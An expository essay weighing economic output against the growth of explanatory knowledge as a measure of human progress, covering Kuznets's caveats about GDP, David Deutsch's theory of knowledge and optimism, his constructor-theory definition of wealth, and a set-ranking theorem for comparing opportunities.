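# Knowledge or Output: Which Is the Right Measure of Human Progress?

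## Progress, knowledge, output and welfare

Human progress is change for the better over time, but people have long disagreed about what standard to judge it by. Since the middle of the twentieth century, governments have in practice mostly used output, so that a country does well if it produces more per person than it used to. A rival view uses knowledge instead. Its best-known defender, the physicist David Deutsch, takes progress to be the growth of explanatory knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is there and how and why it behaves as it does. Most people who argue about output and knowledge care about them at least partly for the sake of welfare, which is how well people's lives go, whether judged by health, satisfaction, fulfilled preferences or real opportunities. It therefore matters how closely output, knowledge and welfare move together.

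### Output

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Only final goods and services are included, to avoid double counting. *Gross Domestic Product*, a short description of the US figures, gives the example of a coat, which is counted while its fabric, buttons and zippers are not, because the price of the coat already covers them.

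Take a country that makes only coats and haircuts.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coats | 100 at $50 | 110 at $60 |
| Haircuts | 1,000 at $10 | 1,000 at $12 |
| GDP at current prices | $15,000 | $18,600 |
| Real output (year 1 prices) | $15,000 | $15,500 |
| Population | 100 | 105 |
| Real output per person | $150.00 | $147.62 |

GDP at current prices, also called nominal GDP, rose by 24 per cent, mostly because of inflation. Real output, which removes inflation by valuing both years at year 1 prices, rose by 3.3 per cent. The population grew faster than real output, so real output per person fell by 1.6 per cent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US accounts, publishes both nominal and real figures, and the growth rate reported in the news is usually the real one.

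The gap between the two can be very large. Simon Kuznets, the economist who directed the first official US estimates, worked with national income, which is similar to GDP but subtracts the wear on buildings and machines. National income fell from $83.0 billion in 1929 to $39.4 billion in 1932, or by 53 per cent. Prices had also collapsed, and in *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) estimated that the fall at constant prices was between 30 and 40 per cent. He could not narrow the range because no price index of the time covered both goods and services, at wholesale and at retail.

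Indices are better now, but statisticians still have to judge how much of a price change reflects a better product, and where products change fast that judgement can affect the result more than anything else. Allin, Coyle and Jackson (2022), in *Moving beyond GDP is key to tackling a world in crisis*, cite work on British telecommunications in which estimated output growth since 2010 ranges from about 0 to about 90 per cent, depending on how the estimate allows for people's growing use of data. Few industries are as hard to measure. Still, real output tracks quantity but only imperfectly tracks quality, and much new knowledge goes into improving quality.

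### Kuznets's warning

The US Senate asked for national income estimates in 1932. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis in *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), Senator Robert La Follette wanted federal spending to pull the country out of the Depression, but deciding where to spend required more information than anyone then collected. In the resulting report, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), Kuznets wrote that the welfare of a nation can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national ...". Critics of GDP have repeated this warning ever since. People who quote it often drop "as defined above", though the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* keeps those words. They tie the warning to a particular definition of national income.

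That definition left out unpaid work within the family and illegal trades such as bootlegging. Kuznets also wrote in the 1934 report that nobody can measure economic welfare adequately without knowing how income is distributed among persons, and that no income figure accounts for how hard or unpleasant the work behind it was. In a passage reproduced in Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, he warned readers not to infer that a 30 per cent fall in real national income means a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income of another is twice as well off. He thought such statements hold only with "a host of 'ifs'".

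Kuznets wanted to revise income measures rather than abandon them. An extract in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* shows that by 1937 he wanted a total that would subtract "dis-service", including all spending on armaments. Official statisticians never adopted that idea, and critics today make similar complaints. Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026) point out in *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP* that GDP rises when a crew cleans up an oil spill but not when a parent looks after a child.

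Income still matters to welfare. A policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, IPSP (2026), quotes the 1934 warning and adds that household income is beyond doubt a major component of household welfare. Kuznets's point was that someone who knows only a country's national income knows too little to say how its people are doing.

### Knowledge

Knowledge is a stock, the amount people have at a given date in their heads and in books, designs and working routines. The growth of knowledge is a flow, the amount they add over a year. On Deutsch's view, a society that has a great deal of knowledge but adds none has made progress in the past and is making none now.

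Output is already a flow, which makes comparisons slippery. If what people know sets how much they can produce in a year, then the stock of knowledge lines up with the level of GDP, and the growth of knowledge with the growth of GDP. It also makes a difference whether one looks at the amount added or at the rate. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of knowledge and adds 5 every year. After twenty years it has 200 units and still adds 5, but its growth rate has halved, from 5 per cent to 2.5. One observer will see steady progress there and another a slowdown. (Nobody has such a unit, of course, and that is a difficulty of its own.)

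Knowledge is easily confused with information, skill and education. Information is far easier to produce than knowledge. A file of random digits holds as much information, in the engineer's sense, as any file of its length can, but nobody could learn from it how anything works. Skill is the ability to do something. A person can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics of balance, or know the physics without being able to ride. A skill also belongs to the person who has it, whereas a theorem or a design is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Education spreads knowledge that somebody already has. When a million children learn to read, their lives may improve enormously, but the sum of what humanity knows hardly grows.

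Knowledge overlaps with skill and schooling, since some craft knowledge exists only as skill and some pupils will become researchers. But a country could raise its average years of schooling for decades and discover nothing, so schooling indicators are at best a rough guide to the growth of knowledge.

### Three claims about knowledge and progress

Someone who thinks that knowledge matters more than output may hold any of the following:

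- **The causal claim:** the growth of knowledge is the main cause of long-run gains in welfare.
- **The constitutive claim:** progress consists in the growth of knowledge.
- **The measurement claim:** an indicator of knowledge would track progress better than an indicator of output.

The causes, constituents and measures of a thing are easy to confuse, but something can be one of these without being either of the others. Exercise makes people healthier, but health does not consist in exercise, since a man who runs every morning may have an undiagnosed tumour. Hours of exercise are not an especially good measure of health either. A doctor may learn more from a patient's resting pulse, although a slow pulse neither constitutes health nor produces it.

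Conversely, a person who accepts the constitutive claim can grant that a discovery left everybody poorer and more frightened and still call it progress. That person can also doubt that anyone will ever find a decent way to count knowledge. On this view, a perfect indicator of knowledge would be a perfect indicator of progress, but only imperfect ones are available, and a bad indicator of knowledge may track progress less well than a good indicator of something closely related.

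Actual positions divide along these lines. *Counting What Counts* (2026), a report to the UN Secretary-General by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, defines progress as "equitable, inclusive, and sustainable well-being" and lists research and innovation among its "enablers". It thus accepts a mild version of the causal claim and rejects the constitutive one. Critics of output had made a similar distinction decades earlier. In his *Introduction* to a conference volume, Moss recalled that in late 1969 critics were attacking gross national product, then the headline figure, both as the wrong goal for a country and as a poor measure of how its economy was doing.

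### The argument for judging progress by knowledge

Put together, the case for knowledge usually has roughly this shape:

1. The growth of knowledge drives long-run welfare.
2. Output tracks both knowledge and welfare poorly.
3. It is possible to track the growth of knowledge.
4. So people should judge progress by the growth of knowledge.

Premise 1, the causal claim, would fail if welfare had risen for long periods in places where people discovered or imported little new knowledge. It would also fail if something else, such as more capital, better government or a fairer distribution, explained most of the gains. A long period in which knowledge grew fast but welfare did not rise would also count against it.

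Premise 2 would fail if output per person moved closely with health, satisfaction and the rest over the periods that matter, and with whatever independent signs of knowledge exist. Some evidence on welfare supports the premise. Malik's *Measuring Human Progress in the 21st Century* reports a test from the UN Development Programme's 2010 Human Development Report. The programme's Human Development Index combines income, health and education, so it is bound to rise somewhat when income does. The test left income out and compared changes in health and education with economic growth. The correlation was weak and statistically insignificant. The demographer Samuel Preston had earlier found no significant correlation between changes in income and changes in life expectancy across 30 countries over 30 years.

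A more recent comparison by Brosio and Giovannini (2026), *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe*, points the same way. GDP per person grew by 25 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in the European Union between 2010 and 2023, while a wellbeing index rose by 1.2 points in the United States and 9.5 in the Union. One of the two researchers helped to write the study behind the index, and any such result depends on what the index includes and how its parts are weighted. Thirteen years is also short for an argument about the long run. The findings that Malik reports are harder to dismiss, but they concern changes over a few decades. They are consistent with a strong connection between the level of income and the level of health, and the UN expert group itself credits GDP growth with contributing indirectly to longer lives and lower infant mortality. All this is suggestive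 evidence for premise 2, but it doesn't show how well output tracks knowledge.

Premise 3 would fail if reasonable indicators of knowledge persistently ranked the same decades or countries differently and nobody had grounds for preferring one ranking. The growth of knowledge would still be real, but no one could use it to measure progress.

The premises are also in tension. If new ideas improve lives mainly by letting people produce more, then stronger support for premise 1 should make output a better guide to both knowledge and welfare, which weakens premise 2. Showing that output tracks knowledge poorly also requires a way to measure knowledge in the first place.

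There is a larger gap between the premises and the conclusion. Even if all three premises are true, a person who values knowledge for its effect on welfare could still judge progress by welfare directly. Similarly, exercise drives health, body weight tracks health poorly, and anyone can log hours of exercise, yet doctors judge health by examining the patient rather than the log. The constitutive claim would close the gap, but it would make premise 1 unnecessary. A defender could instead argue that welfare is even harder to track than knowledge, or that knowledge gives earlier notice of gains that will take decades to reach people's lives. Both are empirical claims, and each needs its own evidence.

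### What a good measure needs

Any measure of progress, whether of output, knowledge or welfare, should pass four tests.

A measure must first be valid, which means that it should change when the thing it represents changes, and for that reason. GDP is a fairly valid measure of market production and a much less valid one of welfare. The UN Statistics Division's *National accounts and its contribution to measuring well-being and sustainability*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts, describes well-being as having many dimensions, some of which no accounting approach can capture. An indicator of knowledge must also be valid, and a count of scientific papers might not be, since it could rise because researchers had begun to split their results into smaller pieces.

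The measure should also mean the same thing in different years, and Allin and colleagues give a case where GDP does not. British productivity growth between the 1960s and the 1980s looked faster than it was, partly because many women moved into paid work and the accounts had never included their earlier unpaid work.

Combining unlike things into a single figure also requires weights, and those weights need a justification. GDP uses market prices, which are reasonable weights for coats and haircuts because they reflect what buyers are willing to give up for one more of each. Theorems and friendships have no market price. One alternative is a dashboard, a set of separate indicators that nobody adds up. But Allin and colleagues note that few of the existing alternatives to GDP offer any guidance on trade-offs, or on what to conclude when one indicator rises and another falls.

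Last, a measure should stay reliable when people are rewarded for raising it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. If a ministry rewards universities for patents, they will file many that they would not otherwise have filed. Kuznets had worried in 1934 about a related abuse, in which opposing social groups seize on national income figures because a simple number is persuasive. GDP meets this standard fairly well, since it sums millions of transactions that people make for their own reasons, and faking a large share of them is hard. Counts of papers, patents or citations are much easier to inflate.

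## Deutsch's account of progress as the growth of knowledge

David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all progress, theoretical and practical, has come from the search for good explanations. *Book Review*, a long summary of the book, quotes this thesis. Deutsch also comes close to saying that progress consists in the growth of knowledge, as well as being caused by it. In *The Principle of Optimism*, the end of the book's ninth chapter, he writes that an optimist "expects the creation of knowledge to constitute progress". He bases both claims on one argument about how people come to know things and what they could do if they knew enough, from which he concludes that every evil comes from not knowing enough.

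### Conjecture and criticism

Deutsch takes his theory of knowledge from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of his book, Deutsch (2011) rejects the common idea that people derive theories from what they observe. Nobody has been to the centre of a star, yet astronomers know what makes stars shine. Repeated observation can mislead even in daily life. By the end of 1999, Deutsch had seen thousands of calendars with years beginning with 19, but he expected the next day's year to begin with 20 because he knew how calendars work.

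On Popper's view, people guess by combining and altering ideas they already have, and then look for faults in the result. Experiments help them choose between guesses but cannot supply guesses or make them certain. Deutsch calls this position fallibilism, meaning that nothing, including scripture and the senses, can guarantee that an idea is true, and that even the best theories probably contain mistakes.

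Inquiry begins with a problem, which for Popper means a clash between ideas. In *The Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch and Naval (2024) discussed how observations of Mercury clashed with Newton's theory of gravity. One could guess that an unknown planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit and calculate the planet's position and mass. That made the guess easy to criticise, and astronomers gradually ruled the planet out, which left Einstein's theory as the only good explanation. Deutsch added that when two ideas clash, usually both are false. He also said that a dispute can do good even if neither side gives way, because people improve their own views while defending them.

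### Good explanations

Criticism works much better on some theories than on others. In the Greek myth of the seasons, Hades kidnaps Persephone, and a contract sealed with a magic seed obliges her to return to him once a year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and makes the world cold. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which is testable and false. But Deutsch thinks that testing it would have taught the Greeks very little. If they had learned that Australia is warm during the Greek winter, they could have said that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself to the south. He also invents a nearly opposite myth that fits the same observations, in which Persephone escapes from Hades and takes revenge every spring by blowing cold air into the underworld, which pushes the hot air up to us.

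The true explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Each detail helps explain the seasons. The moon could not replace the sun in this explanation, because the moon's position in the sky does not repeat once a year. And if both hemispheres had turned out to have the same seasons at the same time, no small change would have saved the theory.

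Deutsch calls an explanation good when it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. Such explanations often have what he calls reach, meaning they solve problems nobody had in mind when they were proposed. For example, an ancient astronomer who explained the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis could have worked out, without leaving the Mediterranean, that lands far to the south have summer in December.

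Deutsch gives no scale for how hard an explanation is to vary. To compare two explanations, people have to understand both and argue about them, which makes good explanations hard to count.

Deutsch claims that people have sought good explanations systematically only since the Enlightenment, when a tradition of criticism took hold in Europe, and that this is why knowledge has grown fast ever since. One reader of *Book Review* objected that people baked and brewed for ages without any microbiology. Deutsch's partial answer is that every rule of thumb relies on some background explanation and tends to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Bakers who believed in bread spirits would have struggled to work out why a batch went flat, but their bread still fed people. Deutsch suggests that people seeking good explanations made the early advances too, but he also says that most of them left no trace, so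 there is little evidence to check. His account of why progress sped up is more convincing than his claim that all progress comes from seeking good explanations.

### What the laws of physics allow

Deutsch next argues that knowledge has no limits except those of physics. Suppose the laws of physics permitted some change, such as turning a sick person into a healthy one, but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew. That would be a testable regularity in nature. In a passage reproduced in *Book Review*, he says that all regularities have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would have to be a law of nature or a consequence of one. But then the laws would forbid the change, which contradicts the assumption that they permit it. So either the laws of nature forbid a change, or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge".

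This argument assumes that nothing in nature is inexplicable. It shows that the right knowledge would be enough, but not that people can get it. Chimpanzees will presumably never understand trigonometry, and some things might be similarly beyond us.

Deutsch argues that human beings are universal explainers, meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. The economist Tyler Cowen doubted this in Conversations with Tyler, saying he was sure he could never understand the distribution of prime numbers. Deutsch replied that nobody understands anything fully, but that people can always understand it better. He said that believing in a fixed barrier to understanding is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural, because whatever lies beyond the barrier might as well be the work of Zeus.

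That is a good reply to someone who thinks the universe itself is incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the more ordinary worry that brains are finite. Another comment on *Book Review* points out that a universal computer has unlimited memory and people do not, and that we might have blind spots we cannot notice. Paper and computers extend our memory, but they may not help much with an idea that no human being could think of. Universality is therefore a conjecture, as Deutsch would say all his beliefs are.

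Deutsch combines universality with the further assumption that what physics prohibits is not necessarily an evil, and arrives at what he calls the principle of optimism: "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He applies it to disease. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out rearranging that object into the same person in good health, so a cure is possible. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge that makes up someone's personality, but not for old age.

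### How people made Oxfordshire habitable

*The Beginning of Infinity*, Sivers's page of extracts from Deutsch's book, includes an example from Oxfordshire, where Deutsch lives. Our distant ancestors would have thought of Oxfordshire the way we think of the moon, as a deathtrap, though we think of the Earth as hospitable. An unprotected human could not survive for long in the county's natural environment. People live there now because other people designed and built clothes, houses, farms, hospitals, an electrical grid and sewers.

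Deutsch's argument can be illustrated by a person in Oxfordshire in January, before anyone has thought of clothing. The person is cold, but the laws of physics allow people to keep warm in a cold place, and the materials for doing so, such as hides, wood and clay, are already there. Somebody guesses that an animal's skin might keep heat in. The first attempt lets the wind through, somebody else complains, and they find a way to join two skins together. In that sense, people died of cold because they did not know how to keep warm.

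Deutsch's point needs qualifying, though, because Oxfordshire also supplies air, rain and soil that nobody there made. Given a planet with air, knowledge explains why people used to die in a place that now supports them. Deutsch would go further and say that with more knowledge people could live on the moon too.

A harder difficulty is that someone sleeping on the streets of Oxford in January can still die of cold a few yards from a heated building.

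### Problems without end

Warmth brought new problems. An open fire fills a hut with smoke, and a large group that survives the winter has to dispose of its sewage. Deutsch sums up the pattern in two maxims, that problems are soluble and that they are inevitable. *Book Review* quotes his description of the growth of knowledge as a passage "from problems to better problems".

When Horgan asked Deutsch for his utopia in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch replied that he opposed utopianism and that progress comes through "piecemeal, tentative improvements". One reason, given in an extract in Sivers, is that people improve their aims as well as their methods, so they would find fault with any society that an earlier generation had thought perfect. Nobody can therefore measure progress by how far a society is from a final, perfect state.

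It also follows that nobody can foresee very far. In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Berry (2011) retells a story from the book. In the 1970s a friend of Deutsch's argued that colour television would split society, because its red phosphor needed europium, a rare element, and only some people would be able to afford a set. Engineers later developed other displays, including liquid crystal ones. Deutsch calls the friend's forecast a prophecy because it assumed that nobody would discover anything relevant. He reserves "prediction" for forecasts that follow from good explanations.

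### Morals, politics and art

For Deutsch, a problem exists whenever things are not as we currently think they should be. Toothaches, puzzles in physics, unjust laws and dull paintings are all problems in this sense.

Many philosophers would object here that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Deutsch agrees, but replies that nobody can derive a scientific theory from observations either. In both science and morality, people guess and criticise. The parallel is helpful but incomplete, because an experiment can contradict a scientific theory in a way that all sides have to accept, and moral arguments rarely end like that. Deutsch acknowledges that the principle of optimism would be false if there were no objective progress in fields such as morality. Anyone who doubts that there are moral truths should therefore reject the principle as he states it.

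In politics, Deutsch follows Popper, who thought "Who should rule?" was the wrong question. On this view, a good system lets people remove bad rulers and bad policies without violence. Deutsch prefers British first-past-the-post elections to proportional representation because a modest swing among voters can throw a government out. He also distrusts coalition compromises. In a passage quoted in *Book Review*, he complains that when a compromise fails, "no one learns anything because no one ever agreed with it". *Book Review*, written ten years after the book, notes that one party had since kept winning British elections.

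In art, Deutsch guesses that some beauty is objective. Flowers evolved to attract insects, yet people find them beautiful too, although flowers did not evolve to attract us. Berry warmly recommends the book but does not believe in absolute beauty. This part of the theory matters less than the part about morals, because if beauty were wholly a matter of taste, Deutsch would lose only one kind of progress.

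### Static and dynamic societies

If people can improve their lives by guessing and criticising, it is puzzling that they hardly did so for most of history. Deutsch's explanation uses memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that affect how people behave and pass from one person to another. In *The evolution of culture*, a 1994 essay he later reworked for the book, Deutsch argues that a meme spreads because it causes people to pass it on, whether or not it benefits them.

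In the book he distinguishes two ways for a meme to last. People may keep an idea because they have criticised it and still find it useful, or an idea may last because it disables its holders' ability to criticise it, as when a child learns to feel ashamed of doubting. He calls the first kind rational and the second anti-rational. Anti-rational memes dominate a static society, in which people, as the essay puts it, could expect to die under much the same values, technology and ways of life as they were born under. Keeping a society that way takes a great deal of suppression, because people are always trying to solve their problems. A dynamic society runs on ideas that survive criticism, and it changes fast enough for its members to notice. Athens and Florence began to become dynamic societies but were cut off. Deutsch counts one lasting example, the West since the Enlightenment, and thinks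 that even it has not finished becoming one.

The historical evidence for this scheme is thin. In another passage quoted in *Book Review*, Deutsch says we can deduce "without historical research" that every earlier society was either static or destroyed within a few generations, because sustained exponential growth of knowledge would have had unmistakable effects. Berry wonders where to place medieval Islamic societies and earlier Indian cultures, which made discoveries in optics and mathematics centuries before Europeans rediscovered them. They seem to fit neither of Deutsch's categories. A society could also learn slowly for a thousand years. Deutsch himself mentions an "imperceptibly slow increase in sophistication" before science, so "static" must mean changing too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime, which is a matter of degree.

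The scheme explains why Deutsch puts the correction of errors first. Any plan contains mistakes that nobody has found yet. A society open to criticism can improve even if it is wrong about many things, but one that has silenced its critics is stuck with whatever it got wrong. He states as a moral commandment that we must not close off the ways people correct errors.

One reader of *Book Review* found the priority chilling. The reader suggested that, on Deutsch's view, nothing would be lost if half of humanity died, so long as the survivors could read instructions for rebuilding. Another replied that Deutsch believes in individual rights, and that the commandment protects each person's means of creating knowledge as well as civilisation's. This answers the charge, but it makes the wrong of killing depend on rights or on the victim's creativity, and most people would think that the victim's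 welfare matters too.

### Soluble in principle and soluble in time

Deutsch's claim that "problems are soluble" is weaker than the claim that we will solve them. He writes that when people have limited time and wealth for removing an evil, either physics rules out removing it within those limits or some method exists that would work. For example, if a patient has a week to live, a doctor who knew everything could perhaps cure the disease in that time with what is in the hospital. The cure would then exist in Deutsch's sense, even though no real doctor would discover it in time. Deutsch includes the deadline in his own account of failure, saying that we fail because "we did not know enough, in time".

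Deutsch illustrates optimism with a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner reasons that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, the horse might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might escape, change the king's mind, or find a trick that makes the horse seem to talk, and only one of these has to work. He concedes that the prisoner may never find a way to teach the horse. The story gives a good reason to keep looking for ideas, but it doesn't show that the prisoner is likely to be alive in two years.

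Most civilisations have perished. In an extract in Sivers, Deutsch says that nearly all of them could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, such as better farming or hygiene. He may well be right, but then problems that were soluble in principle have regularly destroyed the people who faced them. He told Horgan that he worried most about weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. People can learn how to build a weapon before anyone learns how to defend against it. How well lives go therefore depends heavily on the order and speed of discovery, and the principle of optimism does not cover either.

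### Cruelty, conflict and power

Disease fits the principle well because almost everyone wants to be rid of it, whereas some people benefit from other evils. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay by an admirer of the book, grants that the principle may sound absurd and asks whether it is meant to cover Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

Deutsch does mean it to cover such cases. He told Horgan that war is an evil and that it too is due to a lack of knowledge. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a conversation with Naval (2024), he made the same argument about children who take dangerous drugs. He pointed out that society already uses force to stop them and that millions take drugs anyway. If we fail to persuade a child, he argued, there is a reason, and finding a better way is a matter of knowledge.

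With a tyrant, the missing knowledge could be his opponents' or his own. His opponents may not have known how to stop him, which is often true and is compatible with putting all the blame on the tyrant. It is harder to accept that the tyrant himself lacked moral knowledge. A torturer usually knows very well what hurts, and is skilled at the job because of it, but lacks any concern for the victim. Deutsch can call concern a kind of knowledge only by using the word very broadly. He does use his terms broadly, and the 1994 essay counts "emotional preferences" among the ideas that make up a culture.

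Conflicts of interest lead to the same conclusion. When two farmers need the same stream in a dry summer, a new idea may satisfy both, such as a pond to store winter rain. Deutsch is right that people give up on such ideas too early. But if two brothers each want to be the only king, no invention will satisfy both. One of them has to stop wanting it, and Deutsch would have to count that change of heart as learning.

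The person sleeping on the street in Oxford is an example of unequal power. People in the county know how to build and heat a room, but this person lacks money, or a claim on somebody who has it. Deutsch could reply that nobody has yet found the institutions that would house everyone, or the argument that would persuade the rest of the town to pay for them. He treats institutions as embodying knowledge, above all knowledge of how to detect and remove errors. That reply will sometimes be correct, but in other towns everybody may know which policy would work, while the people who would have to pay for it have the votes to stop it.

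If "knowledge" means science and technology, the principle of optimism is a bold claim, and cruelty and unequal power are counterexamples to it. If the word also covers moral understanding, preferences, institutions and the ability to persuade, the counterexamples disappear, but almost anything that would have prevented an evil then counts as knowledge. This is awkward for Deutsch, who says that theories that can easily explain anything explain nothing. He does say that a fundamental limit on the creation of knowledge, or the absence of objective moral truth, would refute the principle. So the principle has content, but no particular evil could count against it.

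When Deutsch calls insufficient knowledge the cause, he also singles out one of several missing things. The person who died on the street would have lived if somebody had known how to end homelessness, but also if somebody had been kinder. Deutsch's choice makes sense for his purposes, because he wants people to look for solutions, but it is a weaker basis for judging progress by knowledge alone. He also needs a broad definition of knowledge, and papers and patents would record only a small part of what it covers.

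### A judgement without a statistic

In December 2025, Deutsch partly agreed with the investor Peter Thiel's complaint that technology has stagnated, when Colwell (2025) put it to him in *David Deutsch*. He said, without citing figures, that fundamental science had stagnated in some respects and that progress in medical science, cosmology, astronomy and quantum physics had been "far too slow".

His theory does not require him to give a figure. Someone who understands the open problems in a field can judge whether people have been solving them, and Deutsch is better placed than most to do that for quantum physics. But other people have no way to check his judgement, and it is hard for them to tell a real slowdown from an expert's impatience. In the 2011 book he wrote that knowledge in the fields relevant to ageing was "increasing exponentially", also without a figure. The two remarks are compatible,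 because something can grow exponentially and still grow too slowly for people who are already old. But without some measure of medical knowledge, nobody can say whether the research slowed between 2011 and 2025 or Deutsch came to expect more of it.

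## Wealth as a set of possible transformations

Deutsch gives no figure for the growth of knowledge, and he thinks wealth cannot be expressed as a number. He told Ferriss, in *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant*, that a person's wealth is "the set of all transformations that you are capable of bringing about". A transformation is a physical change, such as turning flour and water into bread or making a sick person healthy. The definition also applies to a company, a country or the whole world.

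Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, had already defined wealth more strictly, as only the transformations someone could carry out without creating new knowledge. Without that restriction, a medieval village and a modern country would be equally wealthy, because under the principle of optimism either could learn to do anything that physics allows.

### Tasks and constructors

The definition comes from constructor theory, Deutsch's proposal for restating the laws of physics. Physicists usually start with the state of a system and work out what it will do next. Constructor theory instead describes which changes can be caused and which cannot. Suppose an inventor has built a perpetual motion machine that will not run. A mechanic might explain that one axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, and the inventor would fit a different axle. Someone who explained that the machine would violate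 the conservation of energy would save the inventor that work, because no other axle could make it run.

*Constructor Theory of Information* (Deutsch and Chiara Marletto, 2014) states the basic principle that all other laws of physics can be expressed as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. A task is a list of allowed inputs, each with its allowed outputs. Substrates are the things that change, and a constructor is anything that causes the change and can then do it again. In a bakery, the flour, water and fuel are substrates, and the oven and the baker together are roughly a constructor. The task has to include the fuel because the bakery uses it up. Deutsch made the same point to Naval about a Tesla, which can carry someone from Oxford to London only if the task's inputs include some electricity.

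A task is possible if the laws of nature allow something to perform it, and to keep the ability to perform it again, to any accuracy short of perfection. Making penicillin was possible in this sense in the year 1000, though nobody knew how. Deutsch calls a lack of knowledge or wealth a "parochial" obstacle, meaning that it stops particular people at a particular time but is not a law of nature. Wealth is the set of possible tasks that somebody could perform now.

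Constructor theory is unfinished, and *Constructor theory of time* (2025) still presents its principles as conjectures. This has little effect on the definition of wealth, since an economist could ask what a country is able to do without trying to reformulate physics.

Deutsch also defines knowledge in terms of transformations. He told Naval that it is information "which is necessary for a physical transformation". An acorn's genes contain knowledge in this sense, because soil, water and air do not turn into an oak without them. No one has to know the information for it to count as knowledge. Deutsch's 2012 paper illustrates this with the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians kept as a monument, replacing each plank as it rotted. Eventually all the original planks were gone and the first repairers were dead, but the plan of the ship had lasted, along with the ideas that made each generation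 keep repairing it.

This is broader than explanatory knowledge. A recipe counts because the baker needs it to make the bread, even if the baker thinks spirits make the dough rise.

### Why wealth is more than knowledge

Suppose two bakers know the same recipe but only one has an oven. Only that baker can make bread tomorrow. If the oven burns down, the baker loses wealth but no knowledge. Naval suggested to Deutsch that people use physical assets as well as knowledge to bring about transformations, and Deutsch agreed.

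Deutsch nevertheless wrote in 2012 that wealth has always consisted fundamentally of knowledge, although the capacity of "relatively fixed installations" for using natural resources has limited it. He expects this limit to matter much less, and wealth to become almost entirely knowledge, once people build a universal constructor. This is a programmable machine that could perform any task that any other programmable machine could, if necessary by building that other machine first. Nobody has built such a machine, and its owners would still need energy and raw materials.

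Money lets people use knowledge they do not have. Deutsch gave Ferriss the example of someone who cannot paint but can use gold to hire a painter to make a portrait. He said that the set of transformations correlates roughly with money, energy, land and power, but that knowledge eventually outgrows them all. For instance, painters will stop accepting gold once people can fetch it from asteroids. He also conceded that people sometimes get rich without creating much knowledge.

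In the same interview, Deutsch said that whoever thought of mining asteroids had already made them more valuable, though nobody has mined one. This is hard to reconcile with his 2012 definition, because until somebody knows how to mine an asteroid and has the spacecraft, the idea adds nothing to what anyone can do without new knowledge.

Wealth and knowledge can therefore grow separately. A country that builds more ovens of an old design gets wealthier without learning anything, and a chemist may discover a process that no existing factory can carry out.

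### Sets that cannot be ranked

Deutsch told Naval that wealth "can't be quantified as a number", because it is a set of possible transformations. For example, he could not say whether Mozart was richer, in this sense, than the banker Nathan Rothschild. Mozart had created knowledge of musical beauty, and Rothschild had created knowledge of banking.

He then explained this by saying that neither man had more knowledge than the other, which is a different claim. If wealth includes what money can buy, Rothschild could do many things that Mozart could not. But no fortune would have enabled Rothschild to compose *The Magic Flute*. Neither man's set of possible transformations therefore contains the other's, and Deutsch's conclusion still holds.

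Three imaginary villages show how this works. The lists are complete.

| Village | What its people can do | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | bake bread, mend shoes | 2 |
| Barton | bake bread, mend shoes, set broken bones | 3 |
| Corby | bake bread, make candles | 2 |

Barton is wealthier than Ashby because people in Barton can do everything people in Ashby can, and can also set bones. Corby cannot be ranked against either. People in Barton can do more things than people in Corby, but only people in Corby can make candles.

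A serious drawback of this method is that a single item is enough to prevent a ranking. If a country learned to cure a hundred diseases but forgot one old way of glazing pots, nobody could use the method to show that it had become wealthier. Almost any two people or centuries would be unrankable for similar reasons.

### Counting the options

The obvious repair is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, worked out what someone has to assume in order to rank sets this way. They were interested in freedom, and in menus from which a person picks one option, whereas the people of Ashby can bake and mend shoes on the same day. But the theorem holds for finite sets of anything. It has three axioms:

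- **No choice:** any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- **Monotonicity:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank.

Anyone who accepts all three and ranks sets transitively (if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C) must rank sets by size. In symbols, A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|, where |A| is the number of options in A.

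The villages' skills show why. {bread} ties with {candles} by the no-choice axiom, and adding shoes to both shows, by independence, that {bread, shoes} ties with {candles, shoes}. Similarly, {shoes} ties with {bread}, and adding candles to both shows that {candles, shoes} ties with {bread, candles}. So all three pairs tie, and repeating the step shows that any two sets of the same size tie. Monotonicity ranks a pair above a single option, and independence extends this to larger sets, so Barton's three skills rank above Corby's two.

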